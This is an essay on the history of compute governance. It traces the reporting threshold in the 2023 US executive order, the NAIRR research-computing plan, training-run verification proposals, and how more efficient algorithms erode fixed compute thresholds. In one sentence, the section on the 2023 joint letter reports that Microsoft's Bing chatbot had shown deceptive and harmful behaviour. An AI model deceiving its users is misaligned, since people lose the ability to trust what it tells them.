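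The recommendation on measurement was a small but necessary step towards a reporting rule. A law that applies above a compute threshold needs an agreed way to calculate total compute, including whether to count failed runs and early experiments. In 2020 the group was asking for one laboratory to try such a calculation. Nearly four years later, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* noted that developers still had no fully standard method.

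Ben Buchanan of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who later had a part in the executive order, gave policymakers a simpler way to think about the subject. In *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, published in August 2020, he explained modern AI as the product of data, algorithms and computing power. A government could act on each of the three, for example by attracting talented researchers to improve its algorithms or by using export controls to limit a rival's computing power. The paper focused on competition between countries, so it offered little help to an official who wanted to know what an American company was about to train.

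### Watching compute for early warning

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021) came closer to that question. In it, Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Clark, then at Anthropic, argued that AI kept surprising governments. Their examples were facial recognition and deepfakes, whose underlying technology researchers had worked on in public for years. Officials usually learned about these developments by convening experts, which was slow. Whittlestone and Clark wanted permanent staff to track AI the way statisticians track inflation.

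In "Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development" (2021), Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark mostly gave examples unrelated to computing power, such as testing commercial facial recognition systems for bias, counting research papers by country and holding competitions for industrial robots. But they also pointed out that for some systems, such as language models, the compute used in development was directly related to the potential for benefit or harm. Private companies developed many of these systems. If a government knew where people were using large amounts of compute, it could learn early which companies were likely to produce highly capable models.

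This is very close to the purpose of the reporting duty in section 4.2 of the order, but the method was quite different. Officials would estimate compute from published research, as Amodei and Hernandez had done. In a footnote about measuring how companies deploy AI, Whittlestone and Clark wrote that they wanted governments to see only the information an ordinary customer could expect to see, without privileged access to corporate information.

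That was a modest and realistic request in 2021, when laboratories published a good deal about their models. But it was weak as a warning system, because research papers normally appear after training has finished, and a company can keep a model secret by not publishing one. The order instead called for companies to report directly on runs that were planned or under way.

Whittlestone and Clark predicted that if governments ignored their advice, officials would know less and less compared with companies and new systems would surprise them, leading to "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking". Like Altman in 2015, they thanked Luke Muehlhauser and Amodei for comments on drafts, along with Hernandez and others.

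Two months later, Lennart Heim covered the subject more fully in a series of posts called *Transformative AI and Compute*. Heim, who had trained as a computer engineer, explained what compute was, how to forecast it and why it might be suitable for regulation. AI training needed physical space and a lot of energy, and only a few companies could make the chips. He thought controlling access to compute could therefore make AI safer, for example by keeping compute from developers who took too little care. He also published a long list of questions that still needed research.

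By July 2022 compute governance had its own entry on the EA Forum, a forum for the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good. *Compute governance* defined the subject as the part of AI governance "concerned with controlling and governing access to computational resources". The definition did not mention reporting, which became American policy the following year.

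### Better data in 2022

In February 2022 Jaime Sevilla, Heim and colleagues published *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, which replaced the OpenAI estimates with a larger dataset going back to the 1950s. They found that the compute used to train notable systems had doubled roughly every six months since 2010. This was slower than the growth Amodei and Hernandez had found, but it was still a roughly fourfold increase each year.

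Heim and Anderljung (2022) used the results that summer in *Future of Compute Review*, a submission to the British government. Training compute had grown by a factor of 55 million in 12 years, while the world's fastest supercomputer had become only 245 times faster over about the same period. Graphics processors, the chips that most developers used, were doubling in performance per dollar every two and a half years, or improving about 28-fold over 12 years. Most of the growth in training compute therefore came from developers buying or renting more chips and using them for longer.

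This mattered for regulation because a record training run requires a large building and a lot of electricity, which are harder to hide than an algorithm on a laptop. There were also few companies involved. According to the same dataset, private laboratories had produced every system that set a new record for training compute since 2016.

### The four properties of compute

The argument eventually settled into a list of four properties. Girish Sastry of OpenAI, Heim and 17 co-authors set it out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, which dates from February 2024. They held that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and that a few suppliers dominate its production. The table gives their ratings of compute, the other things that go into a model, and the finished model itself:

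| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These judgements don't rest on measurements, but the reasons behind them are mostly good. *Detectability* comes from the size of the equipment. Amazon's cloud division had announced an AI supercomputer with 20,000 H100 chips, which would use more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling and networking. Only around 140 data centres exceeded 100 megawatts in 2023, and many of them were visible from space.

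An official who finds a large data centre still knows little about what it is used for. Most large data centres mainly hold general-purpose computers, and only the owner or customer knows whether the AI chips are training a new model or running an existing one. Owners could also hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, though this would be expensive.

*Excludability* means that the owner of a chip can stop other people from using it. If a cloud company cuts off a customer, the customer loses the computing power immediately. Algorithms are much harder to withhold, because anyone who has read about one can use it. In the 1970s the American government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Data is a little easier to withhold than algorithms, at least until someone publishes it.

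Compute is *quantifiable* because officials can count chips and look up their speed. Talent is much harder to measure, since even a scientist's citation count depends on the field and favours older researchers. But officials cannot tell from the speed of the chips in a data centre how many operations were used to train a model. They would have to get that total from the developer's own records. Sastry, Heim and their co-authors acknowledged the difference between chip speed and total operations in a footnote.

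The *concentration of suppliers* was perhaps the most striking of the four. In 2020, the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for chips made with the most advanced processes, and Samsung had the rest. TSMC depended on a single Dutch company, ASML, for the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon. Nvidia designed over 90% of graphics processors for data centres, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated cloud computing outside China.

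A government does not need all four properties for every policy. Export controls are meant to keep chips away from someone, so they rely on excludability and on the small number of suppliers. A duty to report training runs needs a quantity that companies can calculate, and detectability helps officials notice a company that has not reported. Concentrated chip-making helps little with such a duty unless officials use sales records to check the reports. The properties therefore made a strong general case for targeting compute but did not settle which policy to choose.

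Researchers also could not show that large training runs were the main danger. Sastry, Heim and their co-authors accepted that specialised models that used little compute could be dangerous, but recommended that regulators leave small-scale computing alone. They wanted rules for development as well as use, as *Frontier AI Regulation* also proposed, because copies of a dangerous model are hard to control.

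The finished list came too late to guide anyone in 2022, but most of its points had been made by then. Hwang had written in 2018 that hardware was centralised, easy to monitor and hard to hide. Heim added the physical details in 2021, and a British submission in 2022 described compute as easy to quantify. The case for using compute therefore predated ChatGPT, but the detailed comparison with data, algorithms and talent came afterwards.

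### Muehlhauser's doubts in 2021

The argument that governments *could* use compute left open what they should do with it. In July 2021 Muehlhauser, who by then ran AI governance grants at the foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote about AI policy more broadly in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*. He said it was hard to know which policy goals, if achieved, would clearly improve the chances that very powerful AI would turn out well. For example, tighter regulation in America and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or increase it by giving an advantage to countries with lower safety standards.

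This is important evidence that no finished programme was waiting for a political opportunity. Muehlhauser had followed the subject since at least 2015 and helped decide which researchers got funding, so he would probably have known of such a programme. He published a list of specific policies in April 2023, almost two years later.

It is less decisive about compute governance alone, because a person can know of several detailed proposals and still doubt whether any would help. His essay also came before Heim's series and a year before researchers had to make recommendations to a government.

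### The submissions to the British review

That opportunity came in June 2022, when the UK government's *Future of Compute Review* (2022) began to examine how much computing power British researchers and companies would need. Its call for evidence included a question about the risks of wider use of compute and how to reduce them. Two groups of AI governance researchers replied, and both named their replies after the review.

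Heim and Markus Anderljung wrote the reply from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit in Oxford. It is dated 5 August 2022, less than four months before ChatGPT's release. Its five recommendations covered academic research, controlled access to models, outside scrutiny of powerful models, public computing power and the supply of chips.

The proposal closest to a compute threshold was "tiered access". If the government set up a fund to give academics computing power, researchers who wanted larger amounts would face extra review of how they would foresee and prevent harm. GovAI had also proposed this to an American task force that was planning a similar resource. This was more practical than regulation, because a government can attach conditions to something it gives away without passing a law that binds everyone. But those conditions would not have applied to companies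 that paid for their own chips, and such companies had trained all the record-breaking models.

Heim and Anderljung expected compute to affect regulation eventually, but they did not propose that companies should report large training runs. They reasoned that models trained with more compute tend to perform better, and that better-performing models can do more good and more harm. The amount of compute could therefore become "a particularly important factor" in deciding how heavily to regulate a system. Data mattered too, but there was no agreed way to measure its quality.

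Heim and Anderljung set out this reasoning behind a compute threshold before ChatGPT was released, but they were writing about the coming decades and suggested no figure. The 2023 executive order came less than 15 months after they wrote.

One of Heim and Anderljung's examples shows the limits of the reasoning. Scientists had taken an AI system for discovering medicines and set it to search for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic. It proposed several new toxins that it predicted would be deadlier than known chemical weapons. A rule about large general models can easily miss a specialised system like this one. Heim and Anderljung used the example to argue for controlled access to dangerous models, which would have been more useful in that case than counting operations.

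The other submission came from a group led by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that Whittlestone had joined. Clark and another Anthropic employee, Jared Mueller, co-wrote it (Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues, 2022, *Future of compute review*). The submission's two main recommendations were that academics should get more computing power and that the review should consider how the government could monitor and govern the use of compute in AI development "more broadly".

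That second recommendation went further than GovAI's because it also covered computing power that the government did not provide. Whittlestone and her co-authors wanted a "tiered" system in which monitoring and governance depended on the amount of compute. The system would give officials information about potentially high-risk uses of AI and a way to intervene. They thought this would suit the government's wish for regulation that encouraged innovation, presumably because developers who used little compute would face few demands.

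This submission probably included some form of reporting by developers. When Whittlestone, Avin and others explicitly proposed such reports in 2023, they referred readers to this recommendation for more details. The reference is good evidence that they had been considering reporting before ChatGPT, but it does not show that in 2022 they had chosen a threshold, decided what a report should contain or found a law that would require companies to send one.

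### The joint letter of 2023

The review's final report, published on 6 March 2023, disappointed the researchers. It acknowledged in a short paragraph that AI projects using a lot of compute posed new risks, but made no practical recommendations about them. Whittlestone and Avin then joined Heim, Anderljung and Sastry in a public reply. They signed as individuals, so their views were not necessarily those of GovAI.

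Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues, in *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, called the report a missed opportunity and offered four ideas. Tiered access to public computing power was still there, as was help for academics who wanted to study companies' models. The other two ideas were much closer to the executive order:

- AI companies would have to report training runs above a "very high" threshold, and might later have to apply for a licence for them;
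- companies that provide computing power would have to check who their largest AI customers were, as banks do to prevent money laundering.

This was the first of these British documents to state plainly that a developer should tell the government about a large training run. It suggested that a voluntary trial with a few willing companies could come first. It also presented licensing as a possible later step, after reporting, for the same group of developers.

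The purpose and the instrument were now clear, but the trigger was incomplete. The rule would depend on the compute used in a training run, but a company could not tell whether its next run would be large enough to qualify. The letter also did not identify a British law under which ministers could demand the reports.

The argument had become more urgent since the previous summer. Whittlestone and colleagues cited ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had shown deceptive and harmful behaviour and attracted more public attention than any earlier advance in AI. They also quoted a recent blog post in which Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that major governments should have "insight about training runs above a certain scale". His statement made it harder to dismiss reporting as something only outside researchers wanted.

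The customer checks had a separate origin. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, several 2023 proposals were meant to close a gap in the American chip rules, which stopped Chinese companies from buying certain chips but not from renting them through the cloud. The order's planned reports on foreign customers addressed the same gap. The letter had a wider aim, which included checking customers against blacklists and looking for possible human rights abuses.

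### Checking whether the reports are true

Governments also have to decide whether to believe the reports they receive. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) addressed this problem in March 2023. Chinchilla is a language model from Google DeepMind. Shavit, a researcher at Harvard, wanted governments to be able to detect forbidden training runs even if the developer, or a hostile state, tried to hide them.

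The difficulty is that a harmful model and a beneficial one can be trained on identical chips. The difference is in the code and data, which companies want to keep secret. Shavit therefore proposed a system with three parts:

1. Software built into each AI chip would occasionally save a copy of the model weights in its memory.
2. The developer would keep a record of each training run, including the data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors could then check that repeating the training would produce the weights saved on the chip.
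3. Governments would track AI chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody could build up a secret supply.

Inspectors would not need to examine every chip. If a fraction *f* of a company's chips carry evidence of a forbidden run, and inspectors choose *n* chips at random from a large number, the chance that they miss all the evidence is approximately

(1 − f)ⁿ

If a company has 10,000 chips and 1,000 of them carry such evidence, a random sample of 44 chips would include none of those 1,000 less than 1% of the time. This holds if the evidence is genuine and readable and the company has disclosed all its chips.

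Those assumptions were hard to meet. Companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features, and governments might not be able to find them all. Researchers had methods for proving how a developer had trained a model, but Shavit's proposal needed a new version that could resist cheating by expert government hackers. Shavit described the work as a set of open problems and said it was not a "shovel-ready solution". Even a perfect system would miss small training runs and could not stop people from copying a forbidden model once it existed.

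These gaps were more serious for bans on certain training runs and agreements between rival countries, which give people a stronger reason to cheat than domestic reporting rules do. A domestic reporting rule can begin with companies' own statements, as section 4.2 of the order did. Shavit thought monitoring could support all of these policies, along with rules that required approval before a run, but in March 2023 only self-reporting was close to practical.

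Shavit's list of things an inspector might check included total training compute, the training data and the finished model's test scores. Governments would still have to decide how much compute was too much. Shavit left the search for a principled way to choose thresholds to future work, because nobody could reliably predict a model's abilities from its compute. The order set a threshold seven months later.

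## How did public computing for researchers put compute into AI policy?

While some researchers worked out how governments could monitor companies' computing power, universities were asking the American government to buy computing power for academic research. Their request led to the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a plan to give academics and students the computers, data and technical help that few people outside large companies could afford. The 2023 executive order turned the plan into a pilot programme. The same order introduced the compute threshold, so NAIRR might seem to have led to the threshold.

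### From a research cloud to a task force

The campaign for a national research cloud began at Stanford University. In March 2020 John Etchemendy and Fei-Fei Li, who ran Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, called for a cloud that would let academics use powerful computers and government data over the internet. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence also backed the idea, including in its final report of March 2021. The commission, which Congress had created in 2018, was mainly concerned with competition with China.

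Congress first set up a task force to study whether such a resource was feasible and how to run it. It did so in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law in January 2021. The task force started work that June with 12 members from universities, government and private organisations, including Li and Oren Etzioni. Etzioni had opposed a new AI regulator in 2017, so people could clearly support public computing for researchers without wanting the government to regulate the companies that already had plenty of computing power.

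The task force asked for public comments in 2022, and Anthropic explained in its reply how far universities had fallen behind. The reply is one of 23 in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information (RFI) on Implementing the Initial Findings and Recommendations* (2023). Google's language model PaLM had cost an estimated $9 million to $23 million to train, far more than an academic budget could cover. In 2022, Canada's existing public computing programme could provide only 24% of the graphics processors that researchers requested.

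### The plan of January 2023

The task force finished its work on 24 January 2023, when the White House's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force Releases Final Report* (2023) presented the plan as a roadmap. The final report, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (NAIRR Task Force, 2023), estimated a cost of $2.6 billion over six years. Of this, $2.25 billion would pay for computers, data and other resources, in three rounds of $750 million two years apart. Most of the rest would pay for an independent organisation to run the system.

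Anthropic had suggested something much bigger, a cluster of 100,000 graphics processors costing about $4 billion for three years. Even that was small next to the $124 billion that Amazon, Google and Microsoft together spent on capital projects in 2021, although that total also included offices and warehouses.

The task force expected that NAIRR, at full capacity, would give 75,000 people 1,000 hours each on a machine with four graphics processors. Up to 120 teams a year could also work on problems the size of GPT-3. That model had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training compute was roughly 3 × 10^23 operations by the 6ND rule. All 120 teams together would need less than 4 × 10^25 operations, under half of the order's main threshold for a single model, so almost nobody using NAIRR would have come near the reporting duty.

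The main users would be people at American universities, non-profits and public agencies, along with small companies that had won certain federal research grants. Researchers at larger companies would get only limited access, for work in the public interest. An applicant who wanted about $1,000 worth of computing for a year would fill in a simple form and get an answer within two weeks. Panels of experts would meet every three months to review larger requests. Everyone would have to complete yearly training on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, and an ethics board would help write criteria for judging proposals.

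None of these rules applied to a company that trained a model on its own chips.

### Would it subsidise cloud companies?

The AI Now Institute and the research group Data & Society objected in 2021 that the plan could strengthen the companies whose dominance it was meant to reduce. If the government rented computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, public money would go to those companies and academics would come to depend on their services. The task force also included a vice president at Google Cloud, Andrew Moore.

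The task force's plan partly addressed the critics' concern. NAIRR would combine commercial cloud services with machines at universities and government laboratories, and would eventually have at least 18 suppliers. Officials would hold a new competition every two years and negotiate discounts on cloud services. But the task force left the balance between rented and publicly owned machines to those competitions, so the cloud companies could still win most of the money.

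The worry about dependence is stronger than the worry about subsidy. Even if the cloud companies had won the whole $2.25 billion, they would have received $375 million a year, about 0.3% of what the three largest spent on capital projects in 2021. That would hardly have changed their position, but a university that had built its research around one company's software might have found it hard to switch providers.

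Some useful research needs very little computing power. In *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, Heim and Anderljung (2022) used a study of anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3 as an example. They assumed 10,000 prompts and 10,000 answers of about 20 tokens each, at $0.06 per 1,000 tokens, and estimated that using the model would cost $24. They therefore wanted NAIRR to pay for access to existing models as well as for chips. The same budget would have supported more research, but some of the money would have gone to the companies that owned the models.

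### The pilot and what followed

Section 5.2 of the executive order gave the National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's academic research, 90 days to launch a NAIRR pilot. This part of the order required reports only from federal agencies, which had to list the resources they could contribute. The foundation launched the pilot on 24 January 2024, exactly a year after the task force's report, with computing power from other agencies and from companies including Nvidia and Microsoft.

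The task force had wanted much more than a pilot. In 2023 U.S. senators introduced the CREATE AI Act to establish NAIRR permanently, but it did not pass. At an April 2025 House hearing on the Chinese company DeepSeek, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, said he and some colleagues had reintroduced the bill. He argued that NAIRR would help Americans build competitive AI systems that reflected their own values rather than those of the Chinese Communist Party. His argument was closer to the security commission's than to the universities' original complaint about access.

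The pilot continued after Trump revoked the order in January 2025. His administration's AI Action Plan that July supported a "lean and sustainable" version of NAIRR, and the National Science Foundation then invited bids to run an operations centre. NAIRR was still running at the start of 2026, but without the permanent law the task force had asked for.

### Supplying compute and monitoring it

The arguments for the two policies start from the same facts and then diverge:

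| Starting point | Argument for supplying compute | Argument for monitoring compute |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI needs a lot of compute | Academics cannot do some important research without it | Developers cannot build the most capable models without it |
| A few companies have most of it | This is a problem for the government to reduce | This leaves officials with few companies to watch |
| People can measure it | Officials can divide it among applicants | Officials can set a level at which duties begin |
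| What the government should do | Buy compute and share it | Make companies report how they use theirs |

The case for monitoring, unlike the case for NAIRR, also depends on the claim that models trained with more compute are more likely to be dangerous. Someone could think large models were harmless and still want universities to have them, or fear large models and want companies to report them but see no reason to help more people build them.

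The two policies conflict to some extent, because monitoring is easiest when few organisations can train the largest models, and NAIRR was meant to increase the number of people working near the frontier. The conflict was not serious at the size the task force proposed for NAIRR. Academics with better computers could also help with oversight by testing companies' models for faults.

The task force and the order also measured compute differently. The task force wanted to give researchers credits based on the cost of computer time or storage, which suits a budget. The order's drafters needed to count the operations in a training run, because a developer's bill depends on the price and efficiency of its chips.

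### Where the two ideas met

In a public comment to the NAIRR task force on 30 June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release, Heim and Anderljung asked for the same tiered access to computing power that they proposed in Britain that August. They suggested measuring the tiers in FLOP and setting them at a fraction of the compute used in the final training runs of leading models.

In the lowest tier, researchers would describe their plans and sign a code of conduct, and NAIRR would make occasional spot checks. In the highest tier, they might have to accept outside audits or red-team tests. Heim and Anderljung also thought the thresholds should probably vary by field, because the best protein-folding models needed much less compute than the best language models. Sixteen months later, the executive order set a lower default threshold for biological models.

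This proposal was almost a complete policy. It aimed to reduce the risks of powerful models by requiring a review above a certain amount of compute, though Heim and Anderljung did not choose a number. Like the British version, it needed almost no new legal basis but could not cover companies that paid for their own chips.

In a second comment, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, the AI researcher Andrew Critch and two co-authors proposed that NAIRR adopt "compute accounting", a standard way to record how many operations each project used, modelled on financial accounting. Just as accountants examine large sums more closely than small ones, NAIRR would require more documents from projects that used a lot of compute and would regularly audit them for misuse. The group hoped that companies would copy the method, but did not propose requiring it.

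Anthropic asked for an "enhanced review" of the largest projects' effects on society. Clark, its co-founder, went further in testimony on 29 September 2022 (Senate Commerce Committee, *Securing U.S. Leadership in Emerging Compute Technologies*, 2024). He asked for NAIRR and for more monitoring of AI development, though he mainly wanted the monitoring to show whether the United States was ahead of other countries. Citing the comments by Heim and Anderljung, he also argued that NAIRR would let people decide in public which experiments deserved a large amount of computing power, a decision companies were then making in private. He thought the experience might help the government identify "smart, lightweight regulations" for increasingly powerful models.

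The task force adopted only part of this advice. It agreed that larger requests should face closer review, but the only requirements it listed for them were a description of the work, its funding and an estimate of the computing power needed. These are ordinary requirements for a research grant and far less demanding than an audit or a red-team test.

Some of the same people later worked on rules for companies. In Britain, Whittlestone, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues welcomed plans for a public research resource and, in the same letter, asked for reports on large training runs. Anderljung was also the first author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, whose list of dangerous capabilities closely resembles the order's. In *National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence (Response to the OSTP Request for Information)*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues told the White House science office that regulators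 needed to see more of what frontier developers were doing. The same office had received the NAIRR comments.

However, one person's involvement in both NAIRR and compute monitoring does not necessarily mean the two were connected. Yonadav Shavit commented on NAIRR in June 2022 and proposed a system for verifying training runs in March 2023. His NAIRR comment, written with four co-authors, was about paying and protecting the people who label data and rate AI systems' answers, and did not propose any monitoring of compute.

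None of these documents shows that the drafters of section 4.2 took the reporting threshold from the debate over NAIRR. The two parts of the order went to different agencies and relied on different powers, and only one survived Trump's revocation. NAIRR is therefore better described as a separate policy that Biden's order included alongside the threshold. Its closest connection to the threshold is the June 2022 consultation, where researchers proposed that the government ask more of people who used more compute, when it had no such rule for companies.

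## Do more efficient algorithms defeat a compute threshold?

Compute thresholds rely on a link between training compute and ability, but that link changes as researchers find ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. A dangerous skill that first appears in a model trained with 10^26 operations may need only a fifth as many three years later, so a threshold fixed at 10^26 would no longer cover every model with that skill. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this the most widely discussed structural threat to governing AI through compute.

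Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a capable model, so such models can fall below a compute threshold. The supercomputer limits of the 1990s had the opposite problem, because faster chips put ordinary computers above them.

### How fast have algorithms improved?

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) collected records from logic problems, board games, factoring, physics simulations, operations research and machine learning. Grace, a visiting fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found that in many of these areas better algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware. The rate of algorithmic improvement varied widely. Some programs for planning and scheduling problems had doubled in speed every year on the same hardware, while programs for logic problems had improved by 5% to 15% a year in recent competitions.

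Grace warned that many of the figures were probably optimistic, because people tend to notice and report the fields where progress is fast. Sherry and Thompson later drew on 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers for *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021), and found that around half of all algorithm families had barely improved. Grace's machine learning data also consisted mostly of accuracy scores, which don't show how much compute a developer could save.

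Hernandez and Brown (2020), both at OpenAI, measured that saving directly in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. Their fixed target was the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that started the modern enthusiasm for neural networks. To reach it, a model's five best guesses had to include the right label for 79.1% of the test photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection. They trained newer designs from published code and counted the operations each one needed to reach the target.

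By 2019 the best design, EfficientNet, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet to reach the target. It took 22 times fewer passes through the training photographs, and each pass took half as many operations. The compute needed halved about every 16 months. At the pace of Moore's law, the long-running trend in chip improvement, hardware would have become about 11 times more efficient over the same period.

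The figure of 44 depends on how long AlexNet was trained. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and Hernandez and Brown calculated that the gain would have been 30-fold if its makers had stopped there. They also found much faster progress in machine translation, where the compute needed fell 61-fold in three years, halving every six months.

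In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (December 2022), Erdil and Besiroglu tried to avoid depending on a single target. They gathered published results for more than a hundred image-recognition models and fitted a statistical model that separated the effects of compute, data and better algorithms. Their best estimate was that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every nine months, with a plausible range of 4 to 25 months. They also showed that Hernandez and Brown's method could give rates differing by a factor of about ten, depending on whether the target was easy or hard. An old design can reach an easy target with a little more compute, but might need an enormous amount to reach a hard one.

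### How far does a threshold slip in three years?

If the compute needed for some ability starts at C₀ and halves every h months, then after t months it is

C = C₀ × 2^(−t/h)

Take an ability that needs 10^26 operations in October 2023, when Biden signed the executive order, and look again 36 months later. The table uses Hernandez and Brown's rate and one twice as fast:

| After 36 months | Halving every 16 months | Halving every 8 months |
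|---|---|---|
| Number of halvings | 2.25 | 4.5 |
| Reduction in compute | 4.8-fold | 22.6-fold |
| Operations needed for the same ability | 2.1 × 10^25 | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| Cost, if the first run cost $70 million | $5.2 million | $1.1 million |

To keep covering models of the same ability, officials would have had to lower the threshold to the figures in the third row. If they left it at 10^26 operations, a developer using slightly less compute in October 2026 could build a model that would have taken 4.8 × 10^26 operations three years earlier, or 2.3 × 10^27 at the faster rate.

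The last row starts from Jack Clark's estimate for a run of 10^26 operations and adjusts it for falling hardware prices. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) estimates that AI chips' performance per dollar doubles about every two years.

### Who raised the problem before 2023?

The measurements were available by 2020, but people had mostly collected them for reasons other than setting compute thresholds. MIRI announced that Grace's data were meant to help people understand an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems would rapidly improve their own algorithms. In its blog post about the 44-fold result, OpenAI suggested that policymakers track efficiency to understand how the cost of AI capabilities would change, and that they fund more academic computing. This advice was useful for anybody drafting a compute threshold, but OpenAI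 did not discuss one in the post.

Tim Hwang came closer in 2018, when he cautioned that new methods might reduce the need for computing power. He added that if models could learn from fewer examples, developers might be able to spread training over many smaller machines. That would have weakened his own case for controlling AI through hardware, which relied on training staying in a few large facilities. But he was discussing chips, not compute thresholds.

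Heim and Anderljung's June 2022 proposal for publicly funded computing tied its tiers to the compute used for leading models, so the tiers would have risen as those models grew. A rising threshold spares officials from reviewing ever more projects, but it doesn't address more efficient algorithms, which require lowering the threshold over time.

In May 2023, more than five months before Biden signed the order, Altman told senators that a compute threshold would have to change as algorithms became more efficient.

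### Better algorithms help the leaders too

Pilz, Heim and Brown published the most careful reply in November 2023, using a simple model of what money buys. A developer invests *i* dollars, which hardware turns into a budget of *b* operations, which algorithms turn into performance *p*:

b = f_h(i) and p = f_a(b), so p = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions improve over time. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The *performance effect* is that a given investment buys more performance, for the richest developer as well as everyone else. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) had already described the same two effects for methods that need less data.

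If nobody can yet build a model that finds serious software flaws by itself, better algorithms would let a large AI company do it first. A medium-sized firm would follow some time later, and eventually a hobbyist, but by then the large company would have moved on to something more capable. A compute threshold set near the amount of compute the large company uses would cover the first model with each new ability, but not later models with the same ability.

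This is a strong reply if officials mainly want warning of new dangers. Pilz and colleagues argued that governments could use the time before an ability spreads, for instance to make leading developers test for dangers and share what they find, or to strengthen defences with the best models. But they did not think defenders with better models would always succeed. For example, an excellent protein model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a slightly worse one.

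The leaders' advantage can also disappear. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and after that more compute barely improved them, so everyone could catch up. If a dangerous skill has a similar ceiling, a large developer will not stay ahead for long. Some dangerous abilities may not need a large training run at all. Pilz and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold, a protein-prediction system, took only 10^20 operations to train, a million times below the order's main threshold and a thousand times below its biological one.

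### Which way should officials move a threshold?

Supporters of thresholds accepted early on, in papers such as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, that the numbers would need updating, and the order directed the Secretary of Commerce to update them. It is harder to decide whether to raise or lower them. As algorithms improve, the models below a fixed threshold become more capable each year, but more models also exceed it, because developers are spending more on chips that keep getting cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 81 models would exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, and 165 would exceed 10^25.

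Lowering the threshold would cover the efficient models but also a great many harmless ones, while raising it would keep the number of covered models manageable but miss more models with dangerous abilities. Updating the threshold therefore only helps once officials have decided whether it should track the largest developers or a particular level of danger.

One option is to regulate by "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for the quality of the algorithms. Hernandez and Brown used the idea in 2020. Between 2012 and 2018, the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold and algorithms had become 25 times more efficient, so they estimated that effective compute had grown 7.5 million-fold. They called this part of their paper speculative. If a law used this measure, somebody would have to estimate the efficiency of each company's secret methods before knowing whether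 the company had to report.

Another reply is that a threshold only has to be a rough first filter. Heim and Koessler (2024), in a paper also titled *Training Compute Thresholds*, described effective compute as highly promising but did not expect any measure of compute to be enough on its own. They wanted regulators to combine compute with tests of a model's capabilities or the number of its users. On this view, a large training run is a reason for regulators to examine a model more closely, and they decide what to do based on what they find.

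That works for harmless models above the threshold, since officials can examine and clear them, but it helps less with dangerous models below the threshold, which nobody examines.

### Hooker's critique

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made the fullest case against thresholds in July 2024. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, she called them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". On a public leaderboard of open models, the best daily score among models with up to 13 billion parameters had risen from about 39% to 77% in two years. Aya 23 8B, a Cohere model with 8 billion parameters, easily beat BLOOM, which had 176 billion.

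These comparisons show that a model's size is a poor guide to its ability, but a compute threshold measures training compute, not size. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B has less than a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters, yet by the 6ND rule it took more than five times as many operations to train, because it learned from far more text. Some of the small models' success came from using more training compute, which a threshold does count.

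Hooker's other arguments are stronger. Developers can improve a finished model by letting it search for documents, reason step by step, or produce several answers and pick the best. By one estimate, some of these techniques help as much as multiplying the original training compute by 5 to 20, but this gain doesn't appear in the training total. The total is also hard to define when one company trains a model, a second trains it further and a third combines it with others. Hooker also stressed, as *Frontier AI Regulation* did, that nobody could reliably predict which abilities would appear at a given amount of compute.

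The order's biological threshold had several of these faults. Hooker wrote that one protein model had already exceeded it sixfold without seeming clearly more dangerous than earlier ones. A developer could also avoid the threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training set.

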